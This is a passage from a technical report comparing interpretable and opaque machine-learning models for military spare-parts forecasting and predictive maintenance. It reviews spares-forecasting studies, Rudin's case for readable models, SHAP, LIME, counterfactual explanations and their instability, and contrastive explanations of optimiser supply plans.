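An earlier test found no advantage for machine learning. *Forecasting Parts Demand Using Service Data and Machine Learning* (Posadas, Kruger and colleagues, 2020) examined the generator converter unit of the F/A-18E/F, one of the components that most reduce that fleet's availability. The team wanted to improve on the demand forecasts of the Defense Logistics Agency, which manages more than two million different spare parts. Orders were so infrequent that the best machine-learning models consistently predicted too few. The models did not beat the agency's existing statistics, so the team dropped its planned business cases. The generator unit was also one of the easier components to forecast, because its data were less sparse than the others'.

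Machine learning did better at forecasting maintenance events, which happen more often than parts orders. Posadas and colleagues therefore proposed predicting the repair and then listing the parts it would need. They worked for LMI and recommended its simulation product as an alternative, so their doubts about machine learning were not impartial.

More recent tests use the Royal Air Force's monthly demand for 5,000 spare parts from 1996 to 2002. In *Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?*, Kislinskii and Hameed (2026) compared simple statistical methods with gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. One boosting program, XGBoost, was the weakest method overall. Another, CatBoost, had among the lowest average errors but scored badly on a measure that penalises large errors, because it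 occasionally made them.

Average error is a misleading measure for spares forecasts. If a squadron needs one unit of a part in one month out of ten, a forecast of zero every month has the lowest average absolute error, but a kit based on it would never include the part. Kislinskii and Hameed got their best results by using a simple method to forecast the quantity and CatBoost to forecast whether there would be any demand. Over three months, this cut the average error by 25 per cent and a measure sensitive to large errors by 10 per cent. Over twelve months, the reduction in the second measure shrank to about 1 per cent.

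Chin and colleagues asked whether more accurate forecasts lead to better service. They tested 38 methods on their commercial parts data by replaying 20,330 real orders, counting an order as filled only if every item in it was available. The most accurate method, a weighted moving average, filled 56 per cent of the orders. Croston's method, a readable rule from 1972, ranked 35th for accuracy but filled 86 per cent. It forecasts the size of an order and the gap between orders separately, so a part that customers order four at a time, every eight months, gets a forecast of 0.5 a month.

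Croston's method succeeded largely because it over-forecast, and it needed about 48 per cent more stock than the moving average. When each method used the safety margin that suited its costs, the link between low error and poor service weakened and was no longer statistically significant. But even at the largest margin tested, the most accurate methods filled at most 63 per cent of orders, compared with 97 or 98 per cent for the methods that over-forecast. A planner who wants extra stock could raise the availability target openly instead of relying on a biased forecast.

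On a sample of 500 of the Royal Air Force parts, opaque models were the most accurate. A form of gradient boosting came first, followed by three neural networks pretrained on other time series. The moving average had about twice the error of the best model, and Croston's method had more than eight times. This seems to contradict Kislinskii and Hameed, who used the same records, but they did not test the top-ranked version of gradient boosting, and they measured error differently. XGBoost, which both studies tested, came only 20th here. The ranking of methods for these parts depends on how the analyst scores them. Neither study replayed orders for complete aircraft kits.

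### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that opaque models are usually unnecessary for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. When the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful, she writes, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models and much simpler ones.

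She also objects to explaining an opaque model afterwards. A post-hoc explanation can't match the model everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches the model in 90 per cent of cases, a user doesn't know in which cases it fails to match. Attribution methods, which give each input a share of the credit for a prediction, are one attempt at post-hoc explanation.

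She also argues that people often know something that isn't in the database, and that with an opaque model they can't tell whether the result already reflects that fact or how far to adjust it. In the spares calculation, by contrast, the planner can see that nobody has entered the kit at the destination, and can add it.

Complex models also give people more chances to make data-entry errors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. If clerks make independent errors in 1 per cent of the inputs, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error. She reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is just as accurate.

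Her example closest to military maintenance is the New York electricity grid, where her team predicted failures from typed trouble tickets and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' results differed by at most 1 per cent. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes her attempt to predict manhole fires and explosions. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. Because power engineers could read the simple model, their comments helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions. Maintainers who know which repair codes their colleagues misuse could help the Air Force find and correct faults in its data in the same way.

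### Many models, nearly equal

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from the fact that many different models are often about equally accurate on the same dataset, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Suppose three models predict which of 1,000 valves will fail. A rule based on flying hours gets 890 right, a rule based on landings gets 888, and a neural network gets 893. Chance could easily move each score by 10, so the test gives little reason to prefer the network.

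According to Rudin, noise in the outcomes causes many models to score about the same. When identical-looking valves fail at very different times, for example, no model can predict the failure times accurately, and complex models tend to fit random patterns in the training data. If simple functions can approximate complicated ones well enough, some of the models with similar scores will be simple.

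Semenova, Rudin and Parr showed in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) that, under suitable assumptions, a large enough set of good models is guaranteed to include a simpler one. The size of that set is hard to measure in practice. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin and several colleagues claimed only that there is no trade-off in "many domains", which leaves room for exceptions.

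Rudin's idea of a simple model includes more than straight lines. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds the results:

failure score = *f*₁(flying hours) + *f*₂(age) + *f*₃(landings)

The curve for flying hours might stay flat until 800 hours and then rise steeply, which a straight line can't represent. An engineer can print all three curves on one page and ask why the second one dips at ten years, which may well be due to a data error.

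*No silver bullet* disputes how much people can learn from reading such models. A decision tree might recommend replacing a pump after testing the pump's operating hours, its base and the season, even though the hours alone would have led to the same answer. A mechanic who reads all three conditions may think the season mattered. The article recommends using software to find a correct reason with no unnecessary conditions, which it can do quickly for decision trees. The objection is fair, but it isn't a reason to prefer a neural network, because such reasons are harder to find for neural networks.

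### Where opaque models win

Benchmark evidence has shifted against Rudin's position since 2025. *TabArena* (2025) compares models on tabular data, the format of most maintenance records. On average, the best method for each dataset had 31 per cent less error than the best version of a linear model, but only 8 per cent less than LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program. Linear models are simpler than the ones Rudin recommends, so these results show how much accuracy extremely simple models lose.

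Boosted trees have since lost their lead to tabular foundation models, neural networks that learn from many tables in advance and can then predict on a new one without the usual training. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on one of these models, describes them as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. An October ranking on 51 datasets, in *Thinking in Depth* (2026), supports this. It uses chess-style Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten times out of eleven. The top foundation model, TabFM, led LightGBM by 400 points, and LightGBM led the best linear model by 450.

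Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but give little information about the margin. *TabTune* (2025) reports that foundation models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. On 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, that means 20 to 40 fewer mistakes, which could be valuable or trivial depending on the parts involved.

Rudin has used credit scoring as evidence for readable models. She recounts how Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, found that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), however, the neural network TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets about loan defaults. Both models are opaque, so the result doesn't show that a good scorecard would lose by much. But defaults are noisy, so Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks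 had not made a dent in many noisy problems "because they can't" now looks too strong.

Better interpretable models have narrowed the accuracy gap with opaque ones. The explainable boosting machine is an additive model that fits its curves by boosting and can include a few combinations of inputs that act together. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) ranked it ahead of XGBoost on a collection of regression datasets, which test predictions of a quantity, though TabPFN ranked first. The combinations were chosen using an opaque foundation model, so some of the readable model's accuracy came from an opaque one. An engineer can still inspect every curve in the resulting model.

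*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset gave little help in choosing one. An office that wants a readable model to predict whether a pump will fail within 30 days will therefore have to try several methods on its own records. It should also test an opaque model to find out how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable one.

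A more accurate forecast helps a spares kit only if it changes what the squadron packs. If an opaque model forecasts 2.1 failures of part A instead of 2.0, the first two purchases swap order but the $170,000 kit stays the same. If it correctly forecasts 1 failure, the squadron should buy a second B before the third A. None of these benchmarks measures how often a better forecast would change a real kit. The Air Force could find out by running both forecasts through the last three steps of ASM and comparing the lists.

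The case for readable models is weaker for PANDA's virtual sensors. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate in vision and language, where the right answer is nearly certain once the input is known. Predicting a healthy engine's temperature from the sensors around it is probably closer to those tasks than to predicting which valve will fail next month. The readable alternative, a fixed temperature limit, would miss some early warnings that a virtual sensor can give. An engineer who wants those warnings may have to accept a neural network and look for an explanation afterwards.

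## Explaining the output of an opaque failure predictor

Engineers can't read a neural network line by line, the way a planner can read a spares calculation, so they try to explain its outputs afterwards. Rudin objects that such an explanation can't match the model everywhere, but the approach is common in maintenance research. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024), a survey funded by the US Defense Department, reviewed 102 studies. Slightly more of them explained an opaque model afterwards than used an interpretable one, and the tendency was strongest among studies that predicted time to failure.

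### Why failure predictors are complex

A typical predictor uses readings from 20 engine sensors at 160 moments to estimate the engine's remaining useful life, the number of flights it can make before it fails. The same rise in temperature may be harmless on a hot day and a sign of wear on a cold one, so the model has to evaluate all 3,200 readings together. There are too many combinations for people to write a rule for each. In *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026) calculate that a single table of rules for 13 sensors, with three levels for each reading, would need 3¹³ rules, or about 1.6 million. A neural network learns the patterns from examples instead.

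Researchers usually test these models on C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated jet engines run until they fail, or on its successor N-CMAPSS, which simulates wear under recorded flight conditions. Henry and colleagues compared their own readable model with published N-CMAPSS results. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the error is a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight.

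| Model | Parameters | Error, in flights |
|---|---|---|
| Readable rule tree | 333 | 11.5 |
| Small neural network | 10,631 | 8.2 |
| Deep Gaussian process (a layered statistical model) | 169,401 | 7.3 |
| Convolutional network | 1,030,000 | 12.5 |
| Larger convolutional network | 4,089,465 | 6.2 |

The studies used different engines and inputs, so the table is only a rough guide. The largest network had about half the error of the rule tree, which could matter a great deal to a squadron planning an engine change. But a network with a million parameters did worse than the tree, so a larger model isn't always more accurate.

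Results on real aircraft data are similar. *LiteInception* (2026) used maintenance records from Cessna 172 light aircraft to sort faults into 19 types. A convolutional network with 2.2 million parameters was right 80 per cent of the time, and a version with 70 per cent fewer parameters was right 77 per cent. Several other complex models failed almost completely on the same task.

### Dividing the credit with SHAP

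By far the most common method in the survey by Cummins and colleagues is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP is an attribution method that borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who contributed unequally:

share of input *i* = sum, over every set *S* of the other inputs, of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

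Here *n* is the number of inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set *S*, and *f*(*S*) is the model's average output given only the readings in *S*. The last bracket is the change in that output when input *i* joins the set. The factorials weight these changes so that every order of adding the inputs counts equally.

Take a hypothetical model that predicts whether a helicopter gearbox will fail within 50 flying hours, using one vibration reading and one oil temperature.

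| Readings available to the model | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| Vibration only | 25% |
| Oil temperature only | 10% |
| Both | 45% |

With two inputs, both weights are one half. Adding vibration first raises the risk from 5 to 25 per cent, or 20 points. Adding it after temperature raises the risk from 10 to 45 per cent, or 35 points. Vibration's share is the average, 27.5 points. Temperature adds 5 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 12.5 points. The two shares add up to 40 points, the difference between the starting risk of 5 per cent and the predicted 45 per cent.

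Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP is the only way of dividing the credit that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get nothing, and an input must not lose credit if the model changes to rely on it more. This is a good reason to prefer SHAP to an improvised score, but a division that meets these conditions can still be a poor diagnosis.

Most models can't run with a reading missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the model's outputs. Two inputs have only four combinations of present and missing readings, but 20 inputs have more than a million, so the software tests a sample. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) sampled 400 combinations for each shipment it explained, which took 10,000 runs of the model.

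### What a mechanic can do with 27.5 points

The attribution assigns most of the extra risk to vibration, so it makes sense for the mechanic to check the vibration sensor and its mounting before draining the oil. If the sensor is loose, its reading is unreliable, and the model predicts a risk of only 10 per cent from temperature alone.

If the sensor is working, the attribution is less helpful. A worn bearing, a chipped gear tooth and a loose bracket can all raise vibration, and each needs a different repair. The position paper *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) lists four things that explanations should help maintenance staff find out: which component has the problem, how severe it is, which repair to choose and what caused it. A share of 27.5 points helps staff identify the component but hardly helps with the other three.

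The two shares also don't show that the combination of readings matters. Vibration alone adds 20 points and temperature alone adds 5, so 15 of the 40 points appear only when both are high. SHAP splits those 15 equally, which gives vibration 27.5 points and temperature 12.5. An engineer might recognise high vibration with hot oil as the sign of a failing bearing.

The attributions also do not show how certain the prediction is. They would look the same whether the model that produced the 45 per cent was trained on thousands of gearboxes or on thirty. If a new supplier made this gearbox, the training data may contain nothing like it, yet SHAP will still divide up the 40 points to one decimal place. The developers would have to add a margin of error and a measure of how unusual the readings are.

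Attributions for supply decisions have the same gap. Balfaqih and Arief explained models that predict whether medical supplies will travel by air or by truck and ship. On average, Zambia as the destination moved the prediction 27 percentage points towards truck and ship, and Nigeria moved it 21 points towards air. Port access doesn't explain the pattern, because Zambia and Ethiopia are both landlocked but move the prediction in opposite directions. Balfaqih and Arief suggest that good road corridors may be the reason, but say that SHAP values can't establish this. A planner who treated "Zambia" as a reason to send a truck could choose the wrong transport if the road had flooded.

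### Fitting a simple model nearby

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed a method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). The paper reasoned that a simple formula may imitate a neural network close to one case, even though it can't do so everywhere. LIME makes many altered copies of that case's readings, runs the opaque model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original.

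For a gearbox with a vibration of 6 mm per second and an oil temperature of 95°C, LIME might produce

risk ≈ 45% + 15 points × (vibration − 6) + 0.5 points × (oil temperature − 95)

A mechanic can see from this that a small error in the vibration reading would change the predicted risk far more than a small error in the temperature reading. The formula is inaccurate for readings further away. At an ordinary vibration of 2 mm per second, it gives a risk of minus 15 per cent, while the model gives about 10 per cent.

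Even close to the case, the model may curve too sharply for a straight line to approximate it well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring how closely the simple formula matches the model's predictions for the altered copies, and showing the user the result. A mechanic who saw a poor match would know to ignore the formula. SHAP provides no such warning, because its shares add up to the prediction however complicated the model is.

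### What would have to change

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs, ideally the smallest possible, that would have produced a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the idea for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank customer learns that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured a loan. If the gearbox model raises an alert at a risk of 20 per cent, the counterfactual might be that a vibration of 4 mm per second instead of 6 would have avoided it. Most people will find this contrastive explanation easier to follow than a list of shares.

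Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual explanation requires no knowledge of cause and effect in the world. That makes counterfactuals easy to produce but risky as advice. A bank customer who earns more probably is a safer borrower, but a mechanic could lower the vibration reading and clear the alert by moving the sensor, without repairing the gearbox.

*SurvCF(t)* tries to produce counterfactuals that an operator could act on. It alters only the inputs that people control, such as how hard a vehicle works, and looks for a small change that lengthens the predicted life. The developers then checked whether the prediction reached its target and whether the altered readings still resembled the training data. For a target of 5 per cent more life, the results were:

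| Data | Reached the target | Resembled real readings |
|---|---|---|
| C-MAPSS engines | 73% | 27% |
| N-CMAPSS engines | 92% | 77% |
| Scania trucks | 38% | 95% |

Only the truck data are real, and on them the method usually failed to find a change that worked. When it did find one, the change could be quite specific. For one truck, altering three of eight activity measures raised the predicted life from 77 time steps to 97. But the average suggestion altered 84 per cent of the adjustable measures, and few drivers could follow advice to make small changes to nearly everything they do. The percentages are also consistent with samples of only 15 and 13 engines and 66 trucks. The method aimed for a longer predicted life, and nobody drove the trucks differently to test whether the part actually lasted longer.

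### Do the explanations match the model?

The true reasons for a neural network's prediction aren't known, so researchers test explanations indirectly. In a deletion test, they blank out the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. If it barely changes, the explanation gave high ranks to inputs that the model doesn't use.

Balfaqih and Arief ran this test on records of 5,964 shipments. Replacing SHAP's top five inputs with average values changed the predicted probability of air freight by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for five inputs chosen at random. LIME's top five changed it by 16.3 points. Both methods found inputs that the models relied on.

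In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested three other methods on C-MAPSS engines. Integrated Gradients moves the readings gradually from a neutral baseline to their actual values and adds up the model's response to each reading along the way. Occlusion blanks out small patches of data one at a time. The third method uses attention weights, which are numbers inside a transformer network that determine how much it draws on each moment in the record. Blanking the 20 per cent of the data that each method ranked highest moved the predicted life by about 35 flights for Integrated Gradients and occlusion, but by only 13 for attention.

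That is a large difference on a scale that stops at 125 flights. The comparison isn't clean, because the attention weights came from a different network and Nguyen and colleagues don't report how far blanking random data would have moved the prediction. Still, their advice not to use attention to identify a faulty sensor is sound, because attention as they computed it picks out only moments in time.

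### Different methods, different sensors

*LiteInception*, the Cessna study, compared the five sensors that each of four explanation methods ranked highest for each fault, averaged over 30 correctly classified examples. The four lists shared at most three sensors for any of the 19 faults. They shared none for two faults, both involving leaks or loose parts in the engine's air intake. A mechanic looking for an intake leak could therefore start in a different place depending on which method the software company had chosen.

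Different explanation methods can conflict when applied to the same prediction, which Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) called the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often run into it. In a separate online study with 24 data scientists, 86 per cent of responses came from participants who either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. These data scientists worked with explanations regularly, so a mechanic who sees them occasionally is unlikely to do better.

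Some of the disagreement between SHAP and LIME is harmless because they measure different things. SHAP compares the gearbox with ordinary gearboxes, while LIME estimates how small changes to its current readings would affect the predicted risk. If vibration is so far above normal that small changes no longer affect the predicted risk, SHAP would give it a large share of that risk and LIME would give it a slope near zero, and both would be correct. However, users usually see both results as bar charts labelled "importance", which hides this difference.

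*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it, and lets developers adjust how much they agree. This would spare the mechanic some confusion. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so developers who train for more agreement still need deletion tests.

### Small changes, new explanations

Some methods give a different explanation each time they run on identical readings. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz, 2023) reports this problem with SHAP and LIME, applied to a network that predicts engine life on N-CMAPSS. Almost no explanation repeated exactly when the software filled in missing readings with random noise, but every explanation did when it always used zero, which in the study's data stood for a sensor's average. Developers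 can easily fix this problem, and an investigator who wants to rerun an old alert needs them to.

The same study measured whether similar engines get similar explanations, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. SHAP, though popular, scored 0.23 at best and LIME 0.55. Grad-CAM, which uses signals from inside the network to highlight regions of the data, scored 0.65 and did best on five of the study's eight measures.

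The effect of sensor noise depends on how much there is. Nguyen and colleagues added noise equal to 5 per cent of each sensor's normal variation, and the rankings hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98. *LiteInception* added what was probably much more noise, up to 3 per cent of each sensor's full range, to an example of an intake gasket leak. The network's confidence fell from 85 to 34 per cent, and all four methods' explanations spread out over the whole flight. They should spread out in this case, because the network could no longer clearly identify the fault.

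Retraining is the more serious problem. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a second copy of the same network from a different random start, the correlation between the two sets of explanations was only 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. If a squadron receives a retrained model, the explanation for an engine's alert could change from exhaust temperature to a pressure sensor even though the engine has not changed.

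Explanations vary even more between different types of model. Balfaqih and Arief compared six models whose accuracies were within four percentage points of each other. On average, two models shared roughly three of their top five inputs. Since each explanation passed its deletion test, they probably reflected real differences between the models. This is another case of the Rashomon effect, in which explanations of several equally good models can all be accurate, but the mechanic still won't know which one describes the gearbox.

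### Two sensors on one housing

Correlated sensors make this instability unavoidable. If the readings from two vibration sensors on the same gearbox housing nearly always rise and fall together, a model can predict equally well from either. It may rely mostly on the left sensor after one training run and mostly on the right after another.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of inputs can meet three reasonable requirements at once in this situation. The ranking should be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model relies on; stable, meaning that it stays the same after retraining; and complete, meaning that it places every input above or below every other. These requirements conflict because a faithful ranking puts the left sensor first for one model and the right sensor first for the other, while a stable ranking must be the same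 for both models and a complete ranking can't leave the two sensors tied.

The importance ranking of two correlated inputs can flip in up to half of all retrainings. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of them. Rankings are likely to be less stable for engine data than for most datasets, because temperatures, pressures and shaft speeds all rise with the throttle.

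Correlated readings cause another difficulty for SHAP. The usual shortcut fills in a missing reading as if it were independent of the others, so the software may combine a full-throttle fuel flow with the exhaust temperature of an idling engine. No engine produces those readings together, so the model's output for them means very little, but SHAP still uses it to calculate each reading's share of the prediction.

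Caraker and colleagues' remedy gives up completeness. They train at least 25 models, average the SHAP values and report a tie when two inputs can't be separated, which cuts the rate of flips to below 1 per cent. A tie between two sensors on the same housing loses little, since both direct the mechanic to the same gearbox. But if one of the sensors is faulty, the mechanic needs to know which one set off the alert. And if the squadron runs only one of the models, the average doesn't quite describe the model in use.

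### What attributions can't predict

Mechanics may misread an attribution as a forecast. In the example, vibration contributed 27.5 points to a risk of 45 per cent, but the model's output for a gearbox with normal vibration is 10 per cent, not the 17.5 per cent they would get by subtracting.

The attribution doesn't contain enough information to work out the model's output with normal vibration. A second model might give risks of 5 per cent when both readings are normal, 32.5 when only vibration is abnormal, 17.5 when only temperature is abnormal and 45 when both are. Its output with normal vibration really is 17.5 per cent, but its SHAP shares are also 27.5 and 12.5, so anyone who sees only the shares can't tell which model produced them.

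In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general version. It covers any method whose shares add up to the prediction and that treats separate effects separately, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, users can't count on such a method to beat random guessing about how changing an input would change the output. A positive share doesn't guarantee that raising the input would raise the risk, and a share of zero doesn't mean that the input has no effect.

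This theorem and the deletion tests, in which SHAP did far better than chance, can both be true. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible model, while the tests measured averages on a few actual ones. The tasks also differ, so SHAP can be good at finding the inputs a model uses and still be unreliable about what would happen if one of them changed slightly.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a much simpler approach: running the model again with the input changed. For the gearbox, software could hold the oil temperature at 95°C, try vibration levels from 1 to 8 mm per second and plot the predicted risk at each. The curve would take a fraction of a second to compute and would answer the mechanic's question directly, although it would still describe only the model, not the gearbox itself.

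### Building in the engine's physics

Another reply to these objections is to build a model whose parts correspond to parts of the engine. Engineers call a model physics-informed when they build known physical relationships into it. The readable tree that Henry and colleagues tested on N-CMAPSS follows the engine's layout. Its lowest level estimates the health of the fan, the compressors and the turbines from three sensors at a time. The next levels convert those estimates into damage scores for each component and each shaft, and the top level uses the shaft scores to estimate remaining life.

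The developers first fitted the health estimates to physical values from the simulator, then froze them before training the top levels to predict remaining life. Without the freeze, this later training could have turned "compressor health" into whatever number improved the forecast, making the label meaningless.

A mechanic can use the result more directly than a SHAP chart, because a high damage score for the high-pressure compressor identifies a component. The method also revealed what the sensors can't detect. Of ten health values, three were clearly detectable and three marginally. No set of three sensors gave a usable reading for the fan or the low-pressure compressor. When the developers left isolated fan faults out of the training data and then tested the model on them, the error rose to 19.6 flights, compared with 10 to 13 for most other faults. The model also overestimated how long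 the engines would last, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. An engineer with the list of undetectable components at least knows to inspect the fan by other means.

The tree appears to be less accurate, judging by the table of engine models. Its true disadvantage may be larger, because its developers capped the remaining life it had to predict, which lowers the measured error. The tree also depends on simulated data. The simulator supplies the exact health of every component, which a squadron could learn only by taking engines apart. Every simulated engine also runs until it fails, whereas maintainers repair or replace most real engines before they fail.

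### Checking the explanation and debugging the model

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that engineers who keep using an opaque model should file three results with the work order: the model's accuracy on standard test engines, a deletion test of the explanation method, and a measure of how closely explanations agree after retraining. The office that approves the model could produce these results once for each version. Mechanics wouldn't need to read them, but the office could withhold any explanation that failed.

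Explanations have a stronger record when used to find faults in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted internet posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The program would have failed on posts from anywhere else, and its accuracy score did not reveal this.

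An unreliable explanation does less harm in debugging than in repair work. If SHAP wrongly suggests that a failure model relies on the code for the repair depot, an engineer can find the mistake in a few minutes by changing that input and seeing that the forecast stays the same. A mechanic who acts on a similar mistake may take apart the wrong assembly. Engineers can also compare explanations with evidence from outside the model. Cummins and colleagues describe one group that checked the inputs SHAP ranked highest against the written reports for each fault.

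The Cessna network would benefit from a check of this kind. Battery current was among its most important inputs for nearly every fault, and the most important for leaking or loose rocker covers, mechanical parts on top of the cylinders. *LiteInception* argues that the current reflects engine load. It may, but the network could also have learned a quirk in how the aircraft's electrical readings were recorded before and after repairs. An engineer could investigate by retraining the network without the battery sensor and testing it on aircraft from a different operator.

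## Explaining supply plans made by optimisers and language models

A supply plan is a choice among many possible plans, unlike a forecast that a pump will fail, which events eventually prove right or wrong. An explanation of the plan therefore has to cover the alternatives that the software didn't choose. If a battalion asks for 10 tonnes of fuel and gets 8, its supply officer wants to know what took the place of the other 2 tonnes and whether the battalion could have had them. A chart of the inputs that most influenced the plan won't help much with those questions.

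In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) studied what people ask about plans. They showed 15 participants videos of three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions, 157 of which began with "why". They classed about 90 per cent of the questions as contrastive, meaning they took the form "why A rather than B?". This count is generous, because 75 of the questions asked why the plan included some action at all, and the researchers treated leaving it out as the alternative.

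The study also assumed that people already knew how the planning problem worked. Krarup and colleagues note that when engineers used a planner to automate drilling, users first asked how its model worked, then asked about particular decisions once they trusted it. A newly trained supply officer may well do the same.

### Twenty tonnes of lift

An optimiser is a program that searches for the plan with the highest score within stated limits. US forces were already using planning software in the 1991 Gulf War, when they planned the movement of troops and cargo with the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART). Real plans cover thousands of items, but an example with two is enough to show how the explanations work.

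Suppose an aircraft can lift 20 tonnes to a forward base. The depot has 12 tonnes of ammunition and more fuel than the aircraft could carry. The commander's staff have decided that a tonne of ammunition is worth 5 points and a tonne of fuel 3. If *a* is the tonnes of ammunition and *f* the tonnes of fuel, the optimiser has to

maximise 5*a* + 3*f*, subject to *a* + *f* ≤ 20 and *a* ≤ 12, with neither below zero.

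Ammunition scores more per tonne, so the optimiser loads all 12 tonnes and fills the remaining 8 with fuel. The score is 60 + 24, or 84.

A shadow price is how much the best score would rise if one limit were loosened by one unit. If the aircraft could lift 21 tonnes, the extra tonne would have to be fuel, because all the ammunition is already loaded, so the shadow price of lift is 3. An extra tonne of ammunition at the depot would replace a tonne of fuel on the aircraft, gaining 5 points and losing 3, so the shadow price of ammunition is 2. The shadow price of fuel is zero, because the aircraft already leaves some behind.

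| Case | Ammunition | Fuel | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 12 | 8 | 84 | – |
| One more tonne of lift | 12 | 9 | 87 | +3 |
| One more tonne of ammunition | 13 | 7 | 86 | +2 |
| Commander's alternative | 10 | 10 | 80 | −4 |

An officer who can get either a tonne of lift or a tonne of ammunition should therefore ask for the lift. But a shadow price holds only over a limited range. If the aircraft could lift less than 12 tonnes, each further tonne of lift lost would mean carrying a tonne less ammunition, which would reduce the score by 5 points instead of 3. If the depot had only 15 tonnes of fuel, any lift beyond 27 tonnes would be useless.

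A planner can check a shadow price by changing the limit and solving the problem again. Fellahi (2026) does this in *pyoptexplain* for a workshop that makes chairs and tables, where the shadow price of material is 6.67 per unit. Taking away 20 units of material lowered profit by 133.33, which is 20 times the shadow price.

### Asking for a different plan

The commander in the example would rather send 10 tonnes of each. To explain why the optimiser chose otherwise, the planner adds the commander's choice to the problem as a requirement, solves it again and compares the two plans. The commander's plan replaces two tonnes of ammunition with two of fuel and loses 2 points for each tonne replaced, so it scores 4 points lower. The commander can follow this comparison without knowing how the optimiser searches. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes this kind of contrastive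 explanation as simpler than a full causal analysis.

Krarup and colleagues built software that answers questions about schedules in the same way. It turns the user's question into a constraint, runs the original planner again, and shows the old and new plans side by side, colouring actions that are new, moved or removed. The user can then question the new plan. Most of the test problems needed three minutes of planning time, which is fine for a weekly supply plan but slow for a conversation.

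The software ensures that the new plan includes the user's suggestion, but not that the plan makes good use of it. If a supply officer asks why a third truck is idle, the software might produce a plan that only drives the truck around the yard. Comparing this plan with the original would make the third truck look like a waste of fuel, although a better plan might have used it for a delivery.

The planner can also work out what would have to change for the commander's plan to be the best. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (Fritz and Bukhsh, 2025) does this for electricity networks. It answers "Why was this generator not dispatched?" by searching for the smallest change in demand that would have altered the plan. In the cargo example, 10 and 10 would have been the best plan if the depot had held only 10 tonnes of ammunition.

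Changing the values doesn't work as well. If fuel were also worth 5 points, the commander's plan would tie with every other full load, including the original plan. At any higher value, the optimiser would load 20 tonnes of fuel and no ammunition. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) distinguishes weak explanations, where the change makes the desired plan one of the best, from strong ones, where every best plan has the desired feature. No change to these two values would give the commander a strong explanation for loading 10 tonnes of each.

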